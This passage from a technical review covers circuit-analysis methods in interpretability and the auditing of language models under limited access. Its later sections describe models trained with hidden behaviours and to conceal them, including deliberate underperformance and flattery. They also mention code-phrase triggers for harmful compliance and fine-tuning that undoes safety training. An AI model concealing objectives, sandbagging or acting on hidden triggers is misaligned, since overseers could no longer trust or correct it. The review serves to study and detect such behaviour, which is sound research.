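The transfer results depend on testing only the edges that the method selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a circuit includes only the edge from head A to head B, this looser test also lets head A's normal output reach every other later component.

The looser test can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the universal core. Depending on the model, its accuracy was between 12% and 62% with only the selected edges intact, and between 51% and 99% with all outgoing edges of the same components intact. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. The core was missing many useful edges by design, so the difference should be smaller for a complete circuit.

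This is a serious problem when comparing conditions, because two circuits may use the same components but connect them differently. The looser test restores many of the missing connections to both circuits, so both will seem to work in every condition. The test is still reasonable for a claim about components, such as Wang and colleagues' claim that 26 heads carry out the Mary-and-John task, but it cannot support a claim about particular connections between them.

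### Consistency and specificity

The choice of unit also affects how similar two circuits seem. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, the Mary-and-John task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They asked whether circuits are consistent, meaning the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning a task's circuit matters more to that task than to others.

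For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these individual circuits. They measured consistency as the average share of an individual circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit with the accuracy it lost when they removed each other task's circuit. They ran the procedure with heads and MLP blocks as the units, and again with individual MLP neurons. They also used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that distributes the output's value backwards through the layers.

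| Unit and scoring method | Share of an individual circuit that recurs (median) | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, examples of the same task used nearly the same circuit, but so did examples of different tasks. Removing the addition circuit might hurt performance on science questions about as much as removing the science circuit. The small number of MLP blocks may explain this overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, an individual circuit contains about 23 of the model's 234 components, and MLP blocks made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two sets of 22 must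 share at least 18, whatever the tasks are.

A researcher who compares circuits of this kind will therefore tend to mistake different mechanisms for the same one. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the token that marks the start of the text. Such components may be necessary for any use of the model, so finding them in two circuits is weak evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

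With neurons, the risk is mistaking one mechanism for several. Examples may share a mechanism even when only 4% of the neurons in an individual circuit recur. If each individual circuit were a random 10% of the model's neurons, practically none would appear in half of the examples. In a model with 229,376 neurons, 4% of an individual circuit is about 900 neurons, and removing the recurring ones usually damaged their own task much more than others, though on the Mary-and-John task it did no damage. The remaining neurons may partly reflect the content of each example, such as the particular numbers to add, rather than a different method of adding them.

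Sparse autoencoder latents did not resolve this trade-off. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. For the same task, circuits of heads and MLP blocks from EAP-IG and relevance patching had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. If one team studies addition with EAP-IG and another studies science questions with relevance patching, we can learn very little about the tasks from a difference between their circuits.

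### A procedure for comparing two circuits

These results suggest an order for testing whether a model uses different mechanisms on two sets of prompts, A and B. The researcher should use the same scoring method, units and way of corrupting prompts throughout.

1. **Repeat the extraction within each condition.** Find several circuits from fresh samples of A, and several from fresh samples of B. Bayat Makou and colleagues used three per condition and recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Keep the edges that appear in most of them.
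2. **Compare overlap.** Calculate the Jaccard index for pairs from the same condition and for pairs from different conditions. An index of 0.4 between A and B means little if two circuits from A also have an index of 0.4.
3. **Run each circuit on the other's prompts.** Keep only the selected edges. Compare the circuit from A with the circuit from B on the same B prompts, so that a difference in difficulty does not look like a failure to transfer.
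4. **Swap internal states.** Put activations from a B prompt into a run on an A prompt, at several layers, and check whether the output follows the B prompt.

Transfer should count for more than overlap. If each circuit works on its own prompts but fails on the other's, separate mechanisms are the best explanation. If only one circuit transfers, the researcher should repeat the test with circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit may transfer only because it includes more edges.

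If both circuits transfer, a single mechanism is likely, but each circuit could contain two mechanisms, as the circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding does. This can happen when the prompts in A are mixed. The researcher can shrink the circuits until they barely work, then look at individual prompts. If a small circuit still works on some prompts but fails completely on others, she may need to divide A before comparing it with B.

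Swaps are most informative in the middle of the computation. For the Mary-and-John task, the researcher could replace the output of the heads that detect the repeated name with their output on a sentence of the other kind in which Mary is the giver. If the later heads then choose "John", they can use the signal from either kind of sentence. A failed swap is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that this signal depends more on the position of the repeated name than on its identity, so if the names are at different positions in the two sentences, the signal will point to the wrong word even when the mechanism is the same. The researcher should line up the names before swapping, and first check that swaps between two sentences of the same kind succeed.

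## Testing a circuit after replacing the rest of the model

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, however they found it. They replace the activations outside the circuit with zeros, averages, or activations from another prompt, called the donor, and then compare the output with that of the intact model. This replacement is called ablation. The circuit's components still compute as usual, but some of their inputs are now artificial, so the result depends on the replacement as well as on the circuit.

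### The faithfulness ratio

A common score divides the effect that the circuit reproduces by the effect in the full model:

Φ = (Y_C(x) − Y_C(x_corr)) / (Y(x) − Y(x_corr))

Y is the full model's output measure, such as a logit or probability difference. Y_C is the same measure when everything outside circuit C keeps its activations from the corrupted prompt, x_corr. A score of 1 means that going from the corrupted prompt to the clean one shifts the circuit's output as much as it shifts the full model's.

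The ratio becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Suppose the full model's output shifts by 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.05. Faithfulness is then 2.5, although the outputs differ by only 0.03. On another prompt, the full model shifts by 0.50 and the circuit by 0.40. Faithfulness is 0.8, which is much closer to 1, although the outputs differ by 0.10.

Small denominators explain most of the extreme scores that Wu, Tonin and Cevher found for single prompts. On one subject-verb agreement prompt, the distance of Φ from 1 was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges in GPT-2 small, but rose to about 80 for some larger circuits. Across prompts, the plain difference between the outputs tended to be smallest where the full model's shift was small, even though the ratio was worst there. Another part of the explanation is that importance was spread over more edges on prompts with small shifts, so a circuit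 of fixed size left out a larger share of it.

Averaging the ratios lets a few prompts dominate. The two prompts above have a mean faithfulness of 1.65, but dividing the circuit's average shift by the model's gives 0.45/0.52, or 0.87. Dividing the averages is steadier, but errors in opposite directions still cancel. Also reporting the average absolute difference between the outputs, which is 0.065 here, avoids both problems.

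### What each replacement removes

Suppose a component's activation is 6 when a sentence repeats its first name and 4 when it repeats its second. A later component subtracts 3 from that activation and applies ReLU, so it normally outputs 3 or 1. A researcher replaces the first component's activation on a sentence where it would have been 6.

| Replacement | Activation | Later component |
|---|---|---|
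| None | 6 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 2 |
| Donor with the other name repeated | 4 | 1 |

Replacing the activation with zero removes the information about the names but also the activation's usual level, so the later component produces a value that it never produces in normal use. Replacing it with the average removes the information and keeps the level. Using the donor's activation instead replaces the information with its opposite, which may push the model towards the other answer.

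Averages need to be taken over matched prompts, because the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged only over sentences from the same template. Even then, an average can be a value that no prompt produces, like the 5 in this example. Activations from a donor prompt do occur naturally, but they may not fit the rest of the prompt that receives them.

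### Redundant paths and incomplete circuits

Suppose two paths, A and B, compute the same answer, and the model outputs the larger result. Each path gives 3 on a clean prompt and 0 when ablated.

| Paths left intact | Output |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 3 |
| Neither | 0 |

When either of two paths can produce the output alone, removing just one doesn't change the output, so a researcher who ablates one path at a time would conclude that neither matters. If she instead looks for a circuit that reproduces the output, she can stop after finding one path and miss half of the mechanism, as in the exclusive-or network with two paths.

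Wang and colleagues proposed a test of completeness that reveals the missing half. It removes the same set of components, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compares the average logit differences F:

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

If C contains only path A, removing A leaves the circuit with 0 and the model with 3, so the score is 3. If C contains both paths, the score is 0 for every K. The minimality test uses a similar idea to show that a component is needed. Removing A has no effect while B is present, but it does once B has been removed.

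A full test of completeness would try every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, of which there are about 67 million. Wang and colleagues instead tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a greedy search built up one node at a time. The random sets and whole classes gave small scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, compared with the model's logit difference of 3.56. A circuit with 87% faithfulness could therefore behave very differently from the model after the same heads were removed from both.

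They also tested a simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right name. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46, so the simpler circuit was more faithful. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, although the greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

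### Backup behaviour

The first evidence that this matters in a real model was the 2022 discovery of the Backup Name Movers described earlier. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these heads, only four of which had closely resembled Name Movers before taking over. They did not know whether the same compensation would occur in other tasks.

Later studies found that self-repair was common. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported similar behaviour when models recall facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it on a million tokens of the Pile, Pythia-1B's training data, and found it in many later-layer heads across model sizes and families. The repair was incomplete, so removing a head still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits. For example, if a head adds 2 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, other components have made up 1.5.

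Ranking components by the effect of removing them therefore undervalues those with backups. *The Hydra Effect* warns that such a ranking does not fully reflect the computation of the intact network. Whether backup heads belong in a circuit depends on what the circuit is claimed to explain. They may contribute little to the intact model's answer, but a researcher who wants to predict what happens after deleting the Name Movers has to include them.

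### When the worse circuit scores higher

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether faithfulness can lead a researcher to choose the wrong circuit even when a better one of the same size is available. Replacing the rest of the model changes the circuit's inputs, an effect they call "context distortion". Two circuits may react differently to the same artificial inputs, so one may score higher only because those inputs disrupt it less.

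They measured faithfulness on 100 validation prompts as the negative of the average KL divergence between the outputs of the intact model and the circuit, so higher is better. On 100 other prompts, they measured a behavioural score, Q, which for most tasks is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model, mistakes included. For Greater-Than, it is the share of answers that give a later year. If circuit B is behaviourally better than circuit W, faithfulness misranks them when

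Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

where F is the faithfulness score.

In the first experiment, which used no discovery method, Geng and colleagues started with published circuits for four tasks in pretrained models and known circuits for ten tasks in partly synthetic models. They made rival circuits by replacing between one component and 75% of the circuit with the same number of components from outside it. With donor activations, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of rival circuits on the four pretrained-model tasks. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% with donor activations to 53.4% with zeros, about the same as choosing at random. In those misranked pairs, the accuracy of the circuit with higher faithfulness averaged 25.5 percentage points lower.

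Replacing the rest of the model with zeros was not always the worst method. In comparisons between a rival circuit and the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task, using averages misranked 33.9% of pairs, while using zeros misranked 3.9%.

The second experiment used circuits from four discovery methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which selects edges by optimisation. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The table covers the four tasks in pretrained models.

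| Method | Misranked with donors | With averages | With zeros | Average loss in Q when misranked, donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The overall rate varied little with the faithfulness measure. With donors, it was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the difference in probability.

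To test whether artificial inputs cause misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits, keeping the circuits fixed. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of connections and counted a success only if the same set corrected the ranking on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100. For 60 pairs, restoring signals on a set of the smallest size they tried, about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, was enough.

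### How much the misranking results show

To calculate Q, Geng and colleagues also replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, so Q does not measure the circuit in its normal surroundings. The comparison therefore favours donor activations, because the score and the standard use the same kind of replacement. If Q had used zeros, the rate for zeros would probably have been lower and the rate for donors higher. The rise to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that the two replacements rank circuits differently, but it does not by itself show which ranking is closer to the intact mechanism.

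The partly synthetic models provide some independent evidence against replacing the rest of the model with zeros, because their true circuits are known. On one task, an altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness with zeros than the true circuit in 71.7% of comparisons, even though the altered circuits in those comparisons matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

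The rates for discovered circuits are less alarming than they look. The average loss with donors was only one or two points on a test of 100 prompts, where the standard error for a circuit that agrees with the model 98% of the time could be as high as 1.4 points. Circuits tested on the same prompts share some of this error, but many misranked pairs may still be near-ties that chance put in the wrong order.

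The two scores can also disagree when both are correct. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60 and "John" 0.40. One circuit gives "Mary" 0.49, so its answer is "John", and its KL divergence from the model is 0.02. Another circuit gives "Mary" 0.95, and its KL divergence is 0.56. The first circuit is much closer to the model's probabilities, but only the second gives the model's answer. Geng and colleagues would count the pair as misranked if this pattern held across the prompts.

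The restoration experiment is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine a ranking. But the 100 pairs were not a random sample of misrankings, and the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would be a useful control, since it might reverse many of those rankings too.

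These problems limit what we can infer about mechanisms from the rates, and Geng and colleagues claim only a failure to rank circuits by behaviour. The results still give anyone choosing between circuits a reason to distrust a small advantage that appears under only one replacement.

### Patching along one direction

Researchers can also replace only part of an activation. To patch along a direction *v* of length one, they change the activation *a* to

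a + (p′ − p)v

where *p* is the original activation's projection onto *v* and *p′* is the projection of the activation from another prompt. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that *v* represents the feature that differs between the prompts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this conclusion can be wrong. They give the example of a network that copies its input *x* through three hidden units:

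h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Patching the third unit gives h = (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But when the researcher patches along the diagonal between the first two units, the difference in the first unit makes the second nonzero. This gives h = (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

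They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They looked for a direction representing which name comes first, once in the ninth layer's MLP block and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much patching reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

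| Location | Direction found | Only the part that later components can read | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, and patching the whole activation slightly helped the model. They concluded that the direction had created a pathway the model does not normally use. In the residual stream, they instead removed the part that the Name Movers do not read, and the effect survived both this check and patching the whole activation.

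Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check can also reject a correct direction. In the copying network, they split the third unit's direction into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and a remainder that the output weights map to zero. Patching along the first part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would classify the correct direction as an illusion.

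This calculation depends on leaving the readable part at its shortened length. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, and rescaling the readable part to that length brings the output back to 5. The third unit then passes the check, but so does the diagonal, because the network's single output can depend on only one direction, and both readable parts lie along it. The check cannot distinguish the correct direction from the illusory one in this network, although it can be more informative in an MLP block with hundreds of outputs.

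Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue more generally that a real representation normally has a part that later weights ignore, because activations vary in many directions and nothing forces that variation to avoid the ignored ones. They regard the effects that Makelov and colleagues found as facts about the network's geometry, not illusions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between correct and illusory directions is artificial in the copying network, because rotating the hidden units' axes can swap the two directions' roles.

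In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise the percentage measure. If the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves even though the behaviour hardly changes. This is the small-denominator problem again, but it probably doesn't explain the MLP result, since the model's average logit difference was about 3.5. A stronger objection is that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find relevant structure. They also criticise the factual recall experiments, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. A direction fitted this way may simply insert the other answer.

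The two groups mostly agree about where GPT-2 small stores the order of the names. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching in the residual stream changed the answer in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the MLP block. They disagree mainly about what an effect in the MLP block would mean. A researcher who finds a direction by optimisation should test it on new prompts and compare it with a patch of the whole activation. An effect that appears only along the fitted direction is weak evidence that the intact model uses that direction.

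### Formal hypothesis tests

A faithfulness score does not establish what score is good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned three ideals for circuits into statistical tests and applied the tests to six published circuits.

The equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better on a random prompt. Its null hypothesis is

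|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1

where Δ is the circuit's task score minus the model's. The independence test removes the circuit and asks whether the remaining model's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. It adds random paths to the circuit, measures the effect of removing an edge from them, and checks whether removing each of the circuit's own edges has a clearly larger effect.

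Two circuits that researchers had built into small models passed all three tests. Of the four circuits discovered in trained models, the one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for documenting Python functions passed only the minimality test. The circuits for the Mary-and-John and Greater-Than tasks passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the Mary-and-John circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

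A circuit can fail the equivalence test even when it is very close to the model, because the test does not measure the size of the difference. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt will fail because it never does better than the model, while one that is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half will pass. The size of the difference therefore needs to be reported with the result. Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the data did not reject the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real departure from it.

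They also used easier tests that compare a circuit with random circuits. The Mary-and-John and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Neither circuit meets the ideals, but their faithfulness is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of replacement affected these results too. With donor activations, removing the Mary-and-John or Greater-Than circuit changed the output more than removing the entire model did, but this was not the case with zeros. The larger effect from removing only the circuit could occur if the rest of the model favors the wrong answer. Suppose the circuit contributes 5 to the logit difference and everything else contributes −1.5, for a total of 3.5. If the donor gives neither name an advantage, replacing everything leaves 0, but replacing only the circuit leaves −1.5, which is further from 3.5. Shi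 and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, especially with donor activations.

### Worst-case prompts

Averages can also hide rare failures. A circuit with a KL divergence of 0.01 on 990 prompts and 5 on the other ten has an average of about 0.06, the same as a circuit with 0.06 on every prompt. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore looked for the inputs on which circuits diverge most from the full model. They tested the Mary-and-John, Greater-Than and Python documentation circuits, using donor activations and KL divergence. They argue that a researcher cannot claim to understand the model if the circuit behaves differently on some of the inputs, and suggest that discovery methods could use worst-case scores to find more robust circuits.

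A faithfulness ratio can be extreme because the model's effect, which it divides by, is small. KL divergence doesn't divide by that effect, but a large value can still come from an unusual donor. Rerunning the worst prompts with several donors would show whether the circuit fails on those prompts generally or only when they are paired with a particular donor.

The circuit's worst error in a sample of prompts is only a lower limit on how badly it can fail. If a researcher draws 1,000 independent prompts and finds no failures, she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3% in the population she sampled. A deliberate search is better at finding rare failures, but the failure rate among the prompts it finds does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

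### Matching the replacement to the question

The choice of replacement should follow from the claim that the researcher wants to test.

| Question | Suitable replacement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which components carry the difference between two inputs? | Activations from a donor that differs only in that respect | The donor may push towards another answer |
| Can the circuit do the task if other components keep their usual levels but carry no information about this prompt? | Averages over prompts from the same template | The averages may not occur on any real prompt |
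| Would the model still work if someone deleted these components? | Zeros | Later components lose signals they rely on as constants |

For the sentence about Mary and John, a donor with the names in the opposite order tests how the model uses name order, while a donor with three unrelated names tests how it uses the repeated name. The two donors can give different circuits for the same sentence, and both circuits can be correct.

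All three replacements change the circuit's inputs, so none of them directly tests a claim about what the intact model does. A researcher making such a claim can repeat the test with donors and matched averages, using several donors for each prompt. If the results differ, she can restore the intact signals one group at a time to find the connections responsible. Those connections may carry a constant the circuit needs or belong to a part of the mechanism she left out.

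## Studying a model with limited access

Patching requires access to a model's activations, which the companies that own the leading models seldom give to outsiders. Outsiders can work only with what the owner releases, so the owner partly decides which inputs, layers and training records they can sample. The experiments on Qwen that linked refusal of harmful requests to a direction in activation space depended on access to the model's activations.

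### Text and output probabilities

If an auditor sends a chat model 500 harmful requests and it refuses 480 of them, she can estimate that it refuses about 96% of requests like hers. She can also use prompts to test a claim about the mechanism. If a latent for words like "bomb" caused refusal, the model should refuse a harmless question about bath bombs. She can reject the claim if the model answers, but if it refuses, she still does not know which component was responsible.

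A refusal might come from a separate filter that the company uses to block requests, rather than from the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study the filter and the model separately. Asking the model for its reasons helps little, because language models tend to explain their decisions in ways that don't match how they made them.

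Unlike studying the model in isolation, testing the text output covers the whole system people use, including any filter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this level of access, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Access to outputs also carries fewer risks than deeper access.

Output probabilities can reveal changes that don't appear in the text. Suppose the model's answer to a request starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.999 and "Sure" with probability 0.001. After a small change to the request's wording, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. A system that always picks the most likely word refuses both times, but the log odds, ln(p_Sorry / p_Sure), fall from 6.9 to 1.4. This tells the auditor that the changed words affect refusal, but not which components respond to them. The owner can also distort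 this measure by releasing only probabilities above 1%. "Sure" then disappears from the first answer, and averaging the log odds over the requests that show both words will understate how firmly the model refuses.

### Activations that the owner selects

With activations from harmful and harmless requests, the auditor can compute a refusal direction, train a probe or apply an SAE. These methods let her test whether the model represents harmfulness at a particular layer.

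Casper and colleagues give a similar example about sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor with text access can only collect conversations in which the model does not seem to adapt its answers to the user's politics. If she also has the activations, and no classifier can predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, she has stronger evidence that the model does not adapt. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the classifier and the prompts. She also has to check every token position that later attention heads could read, because the information may be stored at any of them.

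A probe can succeed by finding information that the model does not use. The wording of a request, for example, could separately cause both the probe's reading and the refusal, and the auditor cannot rule this out without intervening. If the owner releases only an early layer and the model computes whether to refuse in the middle layers, a search for the refusal direction will fail because of the owner's choice of layer rather than the model's behaviour.

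Sampling bias arises when a model's owner selects which transcripts an auditor sees. Suppose the model complied with harmful requests in 200 of 10,000 recorded conversations, or 2%, and the owner withholds 180 of those 200 as too sensitive. The auditor sees 20 cases in 9,820 conversations, or 0.2%. She cannot reweight the sample without knowing how the owner chose what to withhold. But if the owner tells her that it withheld 180 conversations, she can at least calculate that the true rate is between 0.2%, if the model complied in none of them, and 2%, if it complied in all of them. Any activations the owner releases with the transcripts will also include few examples of the model's internal state just before it complies.

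### Experiments on the owner's computers

A model's owner can allow interventions without handing over the weights. The researcher sends in an experiment, the owner's computers run it, and she receives the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if she can run any procedure she likes but cannot copy the weights.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a working system of this kind for open-weight models. NNsight is a programming library that converts a researcher's code into a graph of operations specifying where to read activations and write new ones. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, runs the graph together with the model's own computation, on a copy of the model that many users share, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B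 to a high value, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth".

With this access, the auditor can remove the refusal direction during a run and count the remaining refusals. She can also patch components and trace a circuit. But the owner may limit which layers she can change or how many experiments she can run. Exact patching of every edge can take millions of runs, so a quota could restrict her to a shortlist. She also has to trust that the hosted copy behaves like the version the public uses. A different system prompt, for example, could change what the model refuses.

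### Weights without the training data

A researcher who has a model's weights can train her own SAEs, use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, and fine-tune it, all without anyone's permission. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Fine-tuning like this can reveal abilities that the model's refusals normally hide.

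A researcher who has a model's weights but not its training data cannot tell from the weights which inputs to try. Suppose the training data included 1,000 conversations in which the model complied with a harmful request after an unusual code phrase. The weights contain whatever the model learned from these conversations, but she may never see it unless one of her prompts contains the phrase. Her SAE will probably have no latent for it either, unless the SAE's training text contained the phrase. If she had the training data, she could search it for harmful requests that received an answer and find what they have in common.

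Casper and colleagues classify training data, documentation and internal test results as "outside-the-box" access, separate from access to the model. An auditor with the training data and a chat window, but not the weights, could find the code phrase, type it in and see whether the model complies. She could not say how the phrase works inside the network.

With checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different stages of training, the researcher can find out when refusal appeared and what changed in the activations at that point. To show that particular training examples caused refusal, she would have to retrain the model without them, which takes a lot of compute. Even then, her account of the mechanism would still depend on a finite set of prompts, and other accounts could fit the same evidence equally well.

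### Audits with different tools

Casper and colleagues made the main early case for deeper access, arguing that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, and that people who understand a model's computations can make stronger predictions about inputs they have not tried. They supported this with a survey of existing methods, but did not run competing audits with different levels of access.

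Later researchers tested auditors on models with planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such exercises from 2025. In one, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In the other, Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal an objective, and three of four human teams found it. Four teams are too few to separate the value of access to the weights from that of access to the training data or the skill of the investigators. That would take several teams with only the weights, several with only the training data, several with both and several with neither.

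AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of good concealment alone or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

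The agent can use all the tools in addition to ordinary chat. Prefilling lets the agent write the start of the model's answer. Persona sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text without the chat format. Each also has a version in which an auxiliary model generates many varied prompts.

| Tool added to chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
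|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Persona sampling with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Generated prompts added about 17 to 23 percentage points without any change in access. The five tools that use activations clearly helped with only one group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On that group, the tools' average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, they did almost 4 points worse than chat alone.

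More access cannot remove evidence, so the losses must come from how the agent used the tools. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then wasted effort investigating them. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The benchmark probably understates what activations can contribute, because its comparison changes the sample of inputs along with the access. Three of the five tools, including the SAE, read activations only on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, while the generated prompts varied widely and could test the agent's hypotheses. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the activation-based tools helped to find it, which is unsurprising if nobody in the 50 prompts claimed to work at Anthropic. Persona sampling with generated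 prompts found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models wrote messages from users who said they worked there.

The SAE's best reported result was on a model that hid its scepticism about AI regulation, where adding the SAE raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. This gain may be larger than usual, because the model was one of 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had refined their tools. On the same model, prefilling with generated prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

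AuditBench does not measure how much access to the training data would help, because none of the agent's tools provided it. The success of persona sampling suggests that the data would help, since the tool gets the model to reproduce something like its training conversations. Comparing checkpoints can also reveal some of what the missing data contained. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting did. But narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces, as it may have in AuditBench's own models, so behaviours that emerge during ordinary training may be harder to find.

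### Open models as stand-ins

Researchers who cannot inspect a closed model's internals often study an open model instead and assume that the result carries over. The open models they study have usually been weak. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where random guessing scores 25%. Much more capable open models existed, but they were expensive to run. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. NDIF reduces this cost by sharing loaded models between users, but it cannot help with a model whose owner keeps the weights secret.

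Some findings transfer between models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimising prompts against an open model. Anyone can check whether an attack transfers by sending the prompt to the closed model. But text output cannot confirm that a refusal circuit transfers, because two models can refuse the same requests using different circuits, just as either path in the exclusive-or network gave the right answers.

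### A base model's SAE on its chat version

Using a base model's SAE on the chat version is a smaller step, since the two models share most of their training. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested this on six pairs of models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using SAEs trained on the base models' activations from web text. Switching to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The larger effect of the change in text fits the earlier results on refusal in Qwen.

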